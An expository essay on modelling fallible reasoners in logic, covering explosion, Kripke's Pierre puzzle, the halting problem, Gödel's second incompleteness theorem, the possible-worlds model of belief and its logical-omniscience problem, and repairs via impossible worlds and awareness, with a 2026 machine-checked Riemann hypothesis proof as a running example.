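# Modelling Agents That Can Err: Logical Omniscience, Inconsistent Reasoners and Belief Without Deductive Closure

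## Belief, inference and different ways of being wrong

A model of belief describes mathematically what a reasoner takes to be true and what it concludes from that. The standard models describe an ideal reasoner, who believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. Actual reasoners overlook consequences and sometimes contradict themselves, yet they don't then believe everything. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists all study how to describe such reasoners precisely.

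A mathematician might say that 91 is prime and, years later, say that it is not (91 is 7 times 13). The everyday view is that a model of this person should not include anything new about their other beliefs as a result, such as those about geometry or train times. In *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (2016), the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth imagines a colleague who made both statements decades ago, and remarks that one would hardly call the colleague inconsistent on that account. Charlesworth adds that it would be pedantic to point out that "4 is a prime" follows from the two statements. But it does follow by the ordinary rules of logic, as does every other sentence.

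### Formal systems and explosion

A formal system consists of a language, which determines what counts as a sentence; axioms, which are sentences assumed without proof; and rules of inference, which are used to derive new sentences from earlier ones. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences in the list by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of such a proof. Logicians usually also require a mechanical procedure for checking whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this requirement. A computer can then check any proposed proof without interpreting its sentences.

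A set of sentences is closed under given rules when it contains everything that follows from its members by those rules. The theorems of a formal system are closed under its rules because anyone who has proofs of a rule's premises can join them and add the conclusion to get a proof of it. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The sentences a person accepts need not be closed in this way. Someone can accept all the axioms of arithmetic, for example, and have no opinion about whether 91 is prime.

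A system is consistent if its theorems never include both a sentence A and its negation, ¬A ("not A"). It is sound if all its theorems are true. A sentence and its negation are never both true, so every sound system is consistent. But a consistent system can have false theorems, just as witnesses can lie without contradicting themselves.

Now suppose that a system does have a contradiction among its theorems. Let A be "91 is prime" and let B be any sentence at all, for instance "4 is prime". Two steps lead from A and ¬A to B:

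1. From A, infer "A or B". The rule is disjunction introduction: an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its halves is.
2. From "A or B" and ¬A, infer B. The rule is disjunctive syllogism: if an "or" sentence is true and one half is false, the other half must be true.

Nothing in the argument depends on what B is, so a contradiction yields every sentence of the language. This is called explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*. The argument is often named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered it in the twelfth century. In the late fifteenth century the Cologne School blocked it by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, and explosion became orthodox only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century. The Cologne objection has some merit, because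 the only ground for "A or B" was A itself, and the second step relies on "A or B" while also taking A to be false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which contains a contradiction, from a trivial one, in which every sentence holds. Explosion, the classical principle that a contradiction implies every sentence, erases this distinction for classically closed sets. *The Unprovability of Consistency* accordingly treats "no sentence is provable along with its negation" and "some sentence is not provable" as equivalent definitions of consistency. But the distinction matters a good deal for people. The mathematician's recorded statements contain a contradiction but leave out nearly every sentence, including "4 is prime".

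So the contradiction leads a person to believe everything only if their beliefs are closed under both rules. One can avoid this result by weakening the rules or by denying that a person's beliefs are closed under them.

### Four kinds of error

"Being wrong" can mean several things, and a model that treats them alike will go astray.

| Kind of error | In the case of 91 | General form |
|---|---|---|
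| False output | The mathematician says "91 is prime" | The agent believes A, and A is false |
| Conflicting outputs | The mathematician says "91 is prime" on one occasion and "91 is not prime" on another | The agent believes A, and the agent believes ¬A |
| Assent to a self-contradictory sentence | The mathematician says "91 is prime and 91 is not prime" | The agent believes "A and ¬A" |
| Contradiction in the modeller's description | The modeller writes that the mathematician believes 91 is prime and does not believe it | The agent believes A, and it is not the case that the agent believes A |

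A false output may not conflict with anything else the agent says, in which case only someone who knows the facts can spot it. Conflicting outputs are easier to detect, because even someone who knows no arithmetic can see that one of the two statements about 91 is false, though not which. If the mathematician changed their mind between the two statements, they may never have held both beliefs at once. The case is harder if they never withdrew the earlier answer and would still give it when asked in the right way.

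Deriving a self-contradictory sentence from conflicting outputs takes one more rule, adjunction, which combines A and B into the single sentence "A and B". People often contradict themselves across occasions but very rarely say "91 is prime and 91 is not prime", so a model that applies adjunction freely will misdescribe them. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski built a logic around a similar observation in 1948. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one participant in a discussion may assert A and another ¬A, each of them consistent, while nobody asserts the conjunction. One person's assertions over several decades can conflict in much the same way.

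A contradiction in the modeller's description of an agent is the modeller's error rather than the agent's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) points out that someone may believe A and also believe ¬A, but it would be a mistake to infer that this person both believes and does not believe A. The inference is tempting because a careful reasoner who comes to believe ¬A normally stops believing A, but a careless reasoner may keep both beliefs.

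Saul Kripke's example of Pierre shows how easily a modeller can slip into contradiction when describing a confused agent. Pierre learns in France that London is pretty, and says so in French. He then moves to England, learns English, and says in English that London is not pretty, while still accepting the French sentence. *Kripke*, a teaching handout on the puzzle, sets out the reasoning line by line. If sincere assent shows belief, and translation preserves truth, then Pierre believes that London is pretty. But Pierre does not assent to the English sentence "London is pretty", and if that shows a lack of belief, then he does not believe that London is pretty. The modeller's own description is now contradictory, which is a worse problem than Pierre's confusion because explosion applies to the sentences in that description.

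Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. For modelling fallible agents, the simplest repair is to stop inferring that an agent who does not assent to a sentence does not believe the proposition it expresses, or that an agent who believes ¬A does not believe A. Pierre then has two conflicting beliefs, as people often do. A model of a fallible reasoner should allow false outputs, conflicting outputs and even assent to a flat contradiction, while remaining mathematically consistent itself.

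### Arithmetic, programs and the halting problem

Identifying exactly where a reasoner goes wrong requires questions with definite right answers, and much of the theory takes these from arithmetic and the behaviour of computer programs. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, for the next number after a given one, and for addition, multiplication and "less than". One axiom is that x + 0 = x for every x. Others are instances of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. There are infinitely many of these, one for each property the language can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine. Like most mathematicians, Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound,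 which implies nothing about how well anyone uses it.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer program. It follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape divided into squares. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, so results about Turing machines apply to programs in general.

A program is a finite text, so one can label it with a natural number, its code, and give that number to another program as input. Sentences and proofs have codes too, which is how Peano arithmetic can express claims about programs and about its own proofs even though its language is only about numbers. A single program typically has many codes, because one can list its internal states and symbols in any order. An ideal reasoner would never be misled by the choice of code, but a fallible one might say that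 the program with one code stops and deny that the program with another code does, even though they are the same program. Charlesworth explicitly allows for such agents. Their beliefs conflict as in the case of 91, but the conflict is harder to see because the codes differ.

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Many mathematical questions take this form. For example, suppose a program tries each number from 2 to 90 as a divisor of 91, stops if it finds one, and otherwise loops forever. 91 is prime if and only if this program never halts, and it is not prime, because the program halts at 7. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, can be put the same way. Charlesworth observes that a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample,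 and that the theorem is equivalent to the claim that the search never ends. Fermat asserted the theorem in 1637 but published no proof, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Because Fermat's answer was correct for more than 350 years before anyone could justify it, a model of a reasoner should represent an answer separately from its proof.

No program answers every halting question correctly. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short argument. Suppose some program H did answer them all. We could then build a program q that takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when run on its own code. If H answers yes, q loops forever; if H answers no, q halts. When q is run on its own code, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. This rules out a program that always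 answers and is never wrong. A program that sometimes errs is still possible, and the argument as it stands does not show which questions it gets wrong.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this proof, and that Turing designed its machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his paper supplied the framework and proved closely related problems undecidable.

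The other limit relevant to fallible reasoners is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let F be a formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and rules, in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic (Peano arithmetic has more than enough). If F is consistent, then F cannot prove its own consistency. Once proofs are coded as numbers, "F is consistent" can be written as the sentence that no number is the code of a proof in F of "0 is not equal to 0". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the theorem does not rule out establishing F's consistency by means other than a proof in F, and for many systems people can do so.

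The theorem needs the condition "if F is consistent" because an inconsistent system proves every sentence by explosion, including the false sentence that it is consistent. By the theorem, a proof of F's consistency inside F would show that F is inconsistent. The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The enlarged system is unsound because the new axiom is false. It is consistent because otherwise Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

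### Two pictures of an agent

Arguments that apply Gödel's theorem to minds need a way to turn a reasoner into a formal system. The usual method, which the logician Solomon Feferman described in a passage that Charlesworth quotes, is to take the numbers that a Turing machine lists, keep those that are codes of sentences, and close the resulting set under deduction. This treats an agent as a set of beliefs closed under inference. *The Unprovability of Consistency* distinguishes S, the set of sentences a person accepts, from S⁺, the set of everything those sentences entail. If S contains "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime", it may contain little else, but S⁺ contains every sentence. Treating beliefs as closed under inference is unrealistic even for someone who never makes a mistake. A person who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic would have to be able to reach every theorem, and there is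 no upper limit on the length of the proofs.

Charlesworth starts instead from a device that answers questions, and models an agent as a function from a coded question to the agent's first well-formed answer, if there is one. Given two codings of a question about 91, the agent may answer "prime" to one and "not prime" to the other. No rule of inference then determines its answer about 4. Charlesworth's earlier article has the heading "Is An Agent that Makes Mistakes Necessarily Trivial?", and the answer there is no, because a wrong value of the function for one input doesn't restrict its values for others. Since only the first answer counts, the function still has a single value when an agent says yes and later no to the same question.

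Defining an agent as a function from questions to answers leaves out inference. An agent who answers that 91 is 7 times 13, and also that 91 is prime, still fits the definition, and nothing in the function marks one answer as a reason to withdraw the other. Most models of belief keep more of the connection between premises and conclusions, and the standard model keeps all of it. It represents belief by possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways that things might be, so an agent's beliefs are closed under logical consequence.

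## Why the standard logic of belief makes every agent logically omniscient

The possible-worlds model of belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Someone who can't tell whether it is raining considers two situations possible, one with rain and one without, and can rule one out by looking out of the window. Jago (2006) describes a state of knowledge, in Hintikka's framework, as a restriction on the situations that are possible for the agent. We can define belief in the same way, so that an agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every possible world the agent has not ruled out.

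Hintikka's own "model sets" are partial descriptions, just large enough to show that some state of affairs is possible, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*. Most later logicians use complete worlds instead.

### A model with four worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the model with the example of Zoe, who cannot see into a yard and wonders whether it contains a hen and whether it contains a dog. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible worlds. The last column of the table is about a sentence that Zoe will hear from a neighbour in this version of the example.

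| World | Is there a hen? | Is there a dog? | "If there is a hen, there is no dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | false |
| w₂ | yes | no | true |
| w₃ | no | yes | true |
| w₄ | no | no | true |

Zoe hears clucking and rules out w₃ and w₄, the worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so she believes there is a hen. She has no belief either way about the dog, because there is a dog in w₁ and none in w₂. Then the neighbour tells her that if there is a hen in the yard, there is no dog. Zoe believes this and rules out w₁, where it is false. Only w₂ is left, and it has no dog, so she now believes there is no dog. She didn't have to infer this, and the model has no moment at which she has accepted both premises but not yet reached the conclusion.

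The clucking may have come from a recording. If the yard contains a dog and no hen, Zoe has ruled out the actual world and is wrong about both animals. The model can represent such errors.

In symbols, let R(w) be the set of worlds that the agent, in world w, has not ruled out, and let [φ] be the set of worlds in which the sentence φ is true. Then:

The agent believes φ in w if and only if R(w) ⊆ [φ].

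The sign ⊆ means that every member of the set on its left is also in the set on its right. After the clucking, R(w) is {w₁, w₂}, and after the neighbour's remark it is {w₂}.

### Five closure principles

*Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* (Gogoladze 2016) separates logical omniscience into several principles, though logicians often speak of it as one property. Five of these principles follow from the definition by short arguments.

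The laws of logic hold in every world, so a logical truth, such as "there is a hen or there is no hen", is true in all of them. If φ is a logical truth, [φ] is therefore the entire set of worlds, and R(w) must lie inside it. So whichever worlds Zoe has ruled out, she believes every logical truth, including those millions of symbols long.

The case of the dog is an example of closure under believed implication. If Zoe believes φ and believes "if φ then ψ", both sentences are true in every world in R(w). ψ is true in any world where both are true, so it is true throughout R(w), and Zoe believes it. This argument depends on the logic inside each world and on the word "every" in the definition, since both premises have to hold in the same worlds.

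Closure under logical consequence is more demanding, because Zoe need not have any opinion about whether her premises imply the conclusion. Suppose that φ₁, …, φₙ together entail ψ. Then no world makes all the premises true and ψ false, so if R(w) lies inside each of [φ₁], …, [φₙ], it also lies inside [ψ]. The result also follows from the two principles already derived. The sentence "if φ₁ and … and φₙ, then ψ" is a logical truth, so Zoe believes it, and repeated use of believed implication takes her from the premises to ψ. Both arguments hold however long the shortest proof of ψ from the premises is.

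If φ and ψ are equivalent, they are true in exactly the same worlds, so [φ] and [ψ] are the same set and Zoe believes both sentences or neither. Their wording and complexity make no difference, because the definition depends only on the set of worlds in which a sentence is true. Most philosophers who take mathematical truths to be necessary would say that arithmetic holds in every world. If it does, "91 is prime" and "4 is prime" are both true in no world, so on this definition nobody can believe one without believing the other.

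Closure under conjunction is the adjunction rule applied to beliefs. If φ and ψ are each true throughout R(w), then so is "φ and ψ". A person in this model therefore automatically believes the conjunction of all their beliefs, however many there are and however long ago they acquired them.

If an agent believed whatever was true in more than half of the worlds not ruled out, instead of in all of them, some closure principles would fail and others would survive. Suppose three such worlds remained, a, b and c. The agent would believe a sentence true only in a and b, and another true only in b and c, but not their conjunction, which is true only in b. Closure under conjunction would therefore fail, and so would closure under believed implication. The agent would still believe every logical truth, every consequence of any single belief and every sentence equivalent to a belief. Those results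 hold because the laws of logic hold in every world, so changing the number of worlds in which a sentence must be true would not remove them.

Changing R does not avoid logical omniscience either. A modeller can drop some further principles, such as the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that they believe it, because these hold only if R has a certain structure. But closure under believed implication holds whatever R is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, and the arguments for the other four principles don't assume anything about R.

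### Contradictory beliefs and false mathematics

No world makes both φ and ¬φ true, so an agent who believed both would have ruled out every world, and R(w) would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so this agent would believe every sentence in the language. The result matches the principle of explosion, although the agent has not derived anything.

Modellers usually require R(w) to contain at least one world, which rules out agents who believe everything. Parikh (2007) adopts this requirement for belief when describing the standard model in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, and observes that nobody can then believe an inconsistent formula. Because belief is closed under conjunction, nobody can form two contradictory beliefs at different times without withdrawing one of them. The mathematician who called 91 prime and later denied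 it would have to believe everything in the model without this requirement, and cannot be represented in the model with it.

The problem arises even if the mathematician contradicts no one. If arithmetic holds in every world, "91 is prime" is false in all of them, so anyone who believes it has ruled out every world. If worlds need only obey logic, the same thing happens to anyone who believes that 91 is prime and accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic, because the axioms entail that it is not. So the model can represent an agent with a false belief about a hen, but an agent who makes a mistake in multiplication ends up believing everything.

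### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

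The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean: one about when two propositions count as equal, one that permits arbitrary choices, and one about grouping objects into classes.

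Suppose a number theorist accepted those axioms and Lean's rules in October 2026 but said "I don't know" when asked about the hypothesis. The proof shows that the hypothesis follows from what this person accepted. By closure under logical consequence, the number theorist already believed it, and so did everyone else who believed the axioms. If another number theorist accepted the same axioms but came to believe that the hypothesis was false, then in the model that person also believes that 4 is prime. The hypothesis and "91 is not prime" are both true in every world where the axioms are true, so for anyone who accepts the axioms, believing one amounts to believing the other.

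The verification is just as hard to describe in the model. Sutherland reports that the exported proof is more than 61 gigabytes, and that one checking program took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to check it. In the model, the people who ran these programs could learn that a computer had printed a certain message, but they could not come to believe the Riemann hypothesis, because they had always believed it.

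### What kind of idealisation?

Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962. Someone who knows p may fail to notice that p entails q, especially if the sentences are complicated, and Hintikka accepted that we then can't say the person knows q. *Knowledge and Belief* proposed changing what the logic describes. Given what the person knows, q is "defensible" and its denial is "indefensible", whether or not the person notices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that the word "indefensible" treats a limit in the thinker as a fault in the proposition. But the proposal had a lasting effect, because once the formula for "the agent believes q" no longer describes an ordinary belief of the agent, it needs another interpretation.

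A common answer is that the formula describes an idealised believer. In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what kind of idealisation this is and what purpose it serves. Physicists idealise to simplify, while moralists idealise to set a standard, and a model that serves one purpose may not serve the other.

The usual comparison with physics is to a frictionless plane. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, argues similarly that epistemic logic is descriptive, like idealised models in science, and need not tell anyone how to reason. This is convincing for some purposes. Zoe's deductions are so short that ignoring the effort they take makes no difference. Many applications in economics and computer science focus on who has observed what, and the agents' skill at logic hardly matters.

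Parikh points out that even in a small domain, an agent has to do some calculation to be logically omniscient. In his example, Jill thinks about only three atomic sentences. She believes that pandas live in Washington and that the other two sentences are either both true or both false, which leaves two possible combinations of truth values. She can evaluate any compound of the three sentences under both combinations and say whether she believes it, so she is logically omniscient about them. With fifty independent sentences and no beliefs to rule out combinations, there would be about 10¹⁵ to check.

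A good physical idealisation also comes with an account of how real cases depart from it. For example, one can measure how much friction slows a sliding block and add that amount back. Human departures from logic are often large and tend to go in a particular direction. In a question Parikh cites from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and one has to give the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong, yielding to an impulse to say 10 cents that the model of belief has no term for.

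Stalnaker's deeper objection was that a deductively omniscient agent has nothing left to work out and so has no use for reasoning, which means we can't make sense of it computing anything. One can ignore friction when studying falling bodies, but not when studying brakes, because brakes work by friction. Similarly, one can't assume omniscience when studying how people reach conclusions, miss them or get them wrong, because that assumption removes the process being studied.

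### Information that an agent has but cannot use

Stalnaker himself was sympathetic to possible worlds, and one can defend them by separating information from judgement. On this reading, R(w) records which possibilities the agent's information excludes. The agent "believes" q when this information excludes every world in which q is false, though the agent may never have formed the judgement that q. The closure principles then seem unobjectionable. For example, information that excludes every world without a hen also excludes every world with neither a hen nor a dog.

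This reading needs an explanation of why people sincerely say "I don't know" about things that their information settles. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* offers one for some cases. A person walking around in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius and still say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, but the person lacks information about the Fahrenheit scale. Someone who doesn't know the word "dodecahedron" may likewise seem ignorant of the necessary truth that a dodecahedron has twelve faces, when they really just don't know what the English word means.

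The explanation does not cover the number theorist, who knew what the Riemann hypothesis meant. Nor does it help to say that the number theorist did not know whether the sentence expressed a truth, because closure applies to beliefs about words too. If a person knows what each symbol in the sentence means and how the meanings combine, and accepts the axioms, then it follows that the sentence is true, and closure implies that the person already believes it is true.

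Schwarz agrees that ignorance of language explains only the easy cases, and considers a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend then points out that the bishop can move to a certain square, which leaves two options, both of which lose. The player already knew each of these facts. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information but could not access it in the form needed to choose a move.

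That seems the best description of such cases, and it shows a limit of the defence. R(w) may be a fair record of the player's information, but we can't predict the move from it. To explain behaviour by belief, we need to specify which information the agent can use, for which task and within what time. Replacing worlds with a list of sentences stored in memory does not supply this, as Stalnaker saw, because a stored sentence may take longer to find than an unstored one takes to work out.

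### Commitments and ideals

The American philosopher Isaac Levi treated belief as a kind of commitment. Someone who believes the axioms is committed to them and to everything that follows from them, just as someone who signs a contract takes on obligations in clauses they haven't thought through. What the person actually says, thinks and does is their performance, which may not live up to the commitment. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, counts the distinction between commitment and performance among the four cornerstones of Levi's epistemology.

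Levi's reading makes sense of criticism. If someone says that 91 is prime and a friend writes down 7 × 13, the friend has shown that the speaker's other beliefs already commit them to 91 not being prime. The speaker cannot reasonably reply that they never believed anything about 7 times 13. The reading also gives a natural description of November 2026, as the month when mathematicians found out what they had been committed to all along. It allows for learning too, because a person can improve their performance while their commitments stay the same.

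The drawback is that the logic describes only the commitments. Two people who accept the same axioms have the same mathematical commitments, even if one is a child and the other has proved half the theorems in the textbook. Contradictory commitments cause more trouble, because the mathematician who accepts both statements about 91 is committed to "4 is prime". Levi would sensibly say that such a person has to give something up. Until they do, their commitments don't separate what they should say from what they shouldn't, even though their performance is still mostly fine.

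Others treat omniscience as a norm for ideal reasoners. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality requires it. The best formal theories of rationality imply this requirement, but our ordinary evaluations seem to conflict with it, since we don't call people irrational for missing a hard theorem. Smithies argues that these evaluations are compatible with the requirement and even give us a reason to accept it. On this account, logic provides the justification for believing a logical truth, whether or not anyone has found a proof.

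An ideal can be genuine even if no human can reach it, so human incapacity doesn't by itself refute Smithies. But the ideal gives little help in comparing people who fall short of it. In October 2026, a number theorist with no proof who suspended judgement on the Riemann hypothesis was behaving better than one who declared it certain on a hunch. Yet the second had the right belief and the first did not, by the standard of omniscience. A norm for limited agents has to refer to what they can notice. Gilbert Harman's principle, which Gogoladze quotes, is that one has a reason to avoid believing things that one recognises to be inconsistent. This principle doesn't apply to contradictions the agent hasn't spotted, and it doesn't require the agent to believe every consequence of anything.

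### How to tell what someone believes

These defences interpret the formulas in four different ways, but the mathematics is the same under all of them. Parikh thinks logicians should first have a criterion for "measuring" what someone knows, instead of starting with a logic that yields omniscience and then adjusting it.

Parikh's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, yet nobody knew in 2007 whether it was. Mathematicians were aware of the conjecture, so unawareness doesn't explain their ignorance. Parikh argues that computational difficulty doesn't explain it either, because complexity theory measures the difficulty of infinite families of questions and this is a single question. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. This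 last step is a little hasty, since a one-line proof doesn't help someone who has no reason to trust the axiom. But it does show that appealing to "limited computing power" does not yet explain what a particular person believes.

Parikh proposes judging what agents believe by the choices they make. Someone who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella gives evidence of believing that it is raining, and an animal without language can reveal beliefs in a similar way. People also make choices when they answer questions. An agent endorses φ by choosing "yes" when asked "Do you think φ?", denies it by choosing "no", and may also choose "not sure". Parikh defines two ways of falling short of omniscience. An agent who endorses sentences that together entail ψ is incomplete if they fail to endorse ψ, and incoherent if they deny it. The number theorist who said "I don't know" was incomplete, and a colleague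 who accepted the axioms and answered "no" was incoherent. Both are possible people with definite beliefs, and a logically omniscient agent is a special case.

Answers are imperfect evidence. People guess, lie and misunderstand questions, and some work out an answer only because somebody has asked. Words and deeds can also conflict. If a person who wants to stay dry says that it is raining but leaves the umbrella at home, Parikh says we may conclude that they are irrational, or deceptive, or don't know the language, depending on the rest of the evidence. The criterion still lets us test a model of belief against evidence. Parikh complains that the usual repairs lack such a test, including awareness and impossible worlds, which keep much of Hintikka's definition and try to block its consequences.

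## Adding impossible worlds or limited awareness

Hintikka returned to logical omniscience in 1975 and presented it as a conflict between four claims. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets them out roughly like this:

1. A person knows something exactly when it is true at every world that is possible for all they know.
2. Someone can know a sentence without knowing everything it logically implies.
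3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true at every logically possible world.
4. Every world that is possible for all someone knows is also logically possible.

At least one of these must be false, and Hintikka rejected the fourth. A person who can't work out every consequence of what they know can't rule out some options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. Hintikka called these options "impossible possible worlds", and most later writers call them impossible worlds.

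### Worlds described by a list

At a possible world, the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts. For example, "There is a hen and there is a dog" is true only if both halves are. At an impossible world, the modeller instead lists the true sentences directly, so the list may contain the "and" sentence without either half, or a sentence together with its negation.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) adds impossible worlds to the model. R is still the set of worlds that the agent has not ruled out, but it may now include impossible worlds, which lie outside the set W of possible worlds. Each impossible world has a list C of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. The definition of belief is unchanged, but it now covers the impossible worlds in R as well as the possible ones. Logical truth still depends only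 on the worlds in W, so adding impossible worlds changes what agents believe without changing logic.

In Zoe's example, let h be "there is a hen" and d be "there is a dog". In the standard model, only w₂, with a hen and no dog, remains after the neighbour's remark, so she automatically believes ¬d. Now suppose she is tired and has not put the two pieces of information together. Add an impossible world i whose list contains only h and "if h, then ¬d", and let R be {w₂, i}. Both sentences are also true at w₂, so Zoe believes them and nothing else. All five closure principles from the previous section fail.

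| Closure principle | Zoe believes | Zoe does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | (no premise needed) | h or ¬h |
| Believed implication | h; if h, then ¬d | ¬d |
| Logical consequence | h | h or d |
| Logical equivalence | if h, then ¬d | if d, then ¬h |
| Conjunction | h; if h, then ¬d | h and (if h, then ¬d) |

Every sentence in the last column is true at w₂. Zoe fails to believe these sentences only because they are missing from the list at i.

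The model can also represent the mathematician who called 91 prime, later denied it, and never withdrew either statement. If the only world in R is an impossible one whose list includes both statements but not "4 is prime", the mathematician has contradictory beliefs without believing everything. R can't contain any possible world here, because no possible world makes both statements true.

Halpern and Pucella think impossible worlds work best for modelling a person like Alice, who doesn't know whether a large number n is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is not. If arithmetic holds at every possible world, one of the two is impossible, but Alice can't tell which. With three such numbers, she considers eight worlds, seven of them impossible. When she works out that the first number is prime, she rules out the four worlds where it is not, just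 as she could rule out worlds by observation.

The modeller must then decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a loose description of the situation and removing the worlds that fail some simple test. It might remove worlds where 3 is not prime, for example, but could not determine whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime. They admit that choosing the worlds can be difficult, and that researchers have written much more about what impossible worlds are than about how to construct them.

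Hintikka's own supply came from the logician Veikko Rantala, who treated the words "every" and "some" as instructions to draw an object from an urn. In ordinary logic the contents of the urn never change. In Rantala's models they may change between draws. Suppose that the urn offers Ann and Bob at the first two draws but only Ann at the third, and compare two sentences:

- For every x, there is a y different from x.
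- For every x and every y, there is a z different from y.

The two sentences are equivalent in ordinary logic, because the choice of x makes no difference to the second one. The first sentence is true of this urn, since whoever is drawn first, the second draw can produce the other person. But the second sentence is false, because if the second draw produces Ann, the third can't produce anyone else. A person who thinks only two draws ahead would not notice anything odd about this urn.

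Urns define "subtly impossible" precisely, with a rule instead of an arbitrary list. But they only affect reasoning with "every" and "some". "And", "or", "not" and "if" behave as usual, so Zoe would still automatically believe that there is no dog.

### Awareness as a filter on sentences

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different repair in 1988. They kept only possible worlds in the model and added, for each world w, a set A(w) of sentences that the agent is aware of. The definition of belief then has two conditions:

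The agent explicitly believes φ in w if and only if R ⊆ [φ] and φ is in A(w).

The first condition alone defines implicit belief, which is belief in the standard model. Explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness.

To model Zoe, let R be {w₂} and let A(w₂) contain only h and "if h, then ¬d". Zoe explicitly believes only those two sentences, so the table above still applies, but in this model she also implicitly believes ¬d. The awareness model therefore distinguishes the information she has from the part of it she has put to use, which is the distinction needed to describe the chess player's blunder.

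It is less clear what "aware" means. The most natural reading is that a person can't have beliefs about something they have no concept of. According to Halpern and Pucella, the standard models of unawareness in economics amount to making the agent unaware of certain basic statements and of exactly those sentences that contain them. Zoe has the concepts of a hen and a dog, so on this reading she is aware of every sentence in the table, and all the closure principles hold for her again. Closure under believed implication returns even under the weaker requirement that anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts, as Rasmussen (2015) notes in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*. Zoe is aware of "if h, then ¬d", so she would be aware of ¬d and would believe it.

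To represent Zoe's oversight, the modeller has to let A(w) be an arbitrary set, and "aware of φ" then means something like "has worked out φ". The set records the results of her thinking but doesn't explain them. Parikh's complaint that such repairs only block unwanted consequences seems fair here.

Sometimes it is enough to record which sentences an agent is aware of. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know or care which algorithm Eve uses. She can consider some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where Eve is not, and give each group a probability. The awareness model is less natural for Alice's own ignorance about whether n is prime. If n is prime, the model needs only one world, where n is prime and Alice is unaware of the sentence "n is prime". She then fails to believe that n is prime,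 even though she considers no world where it is composite.

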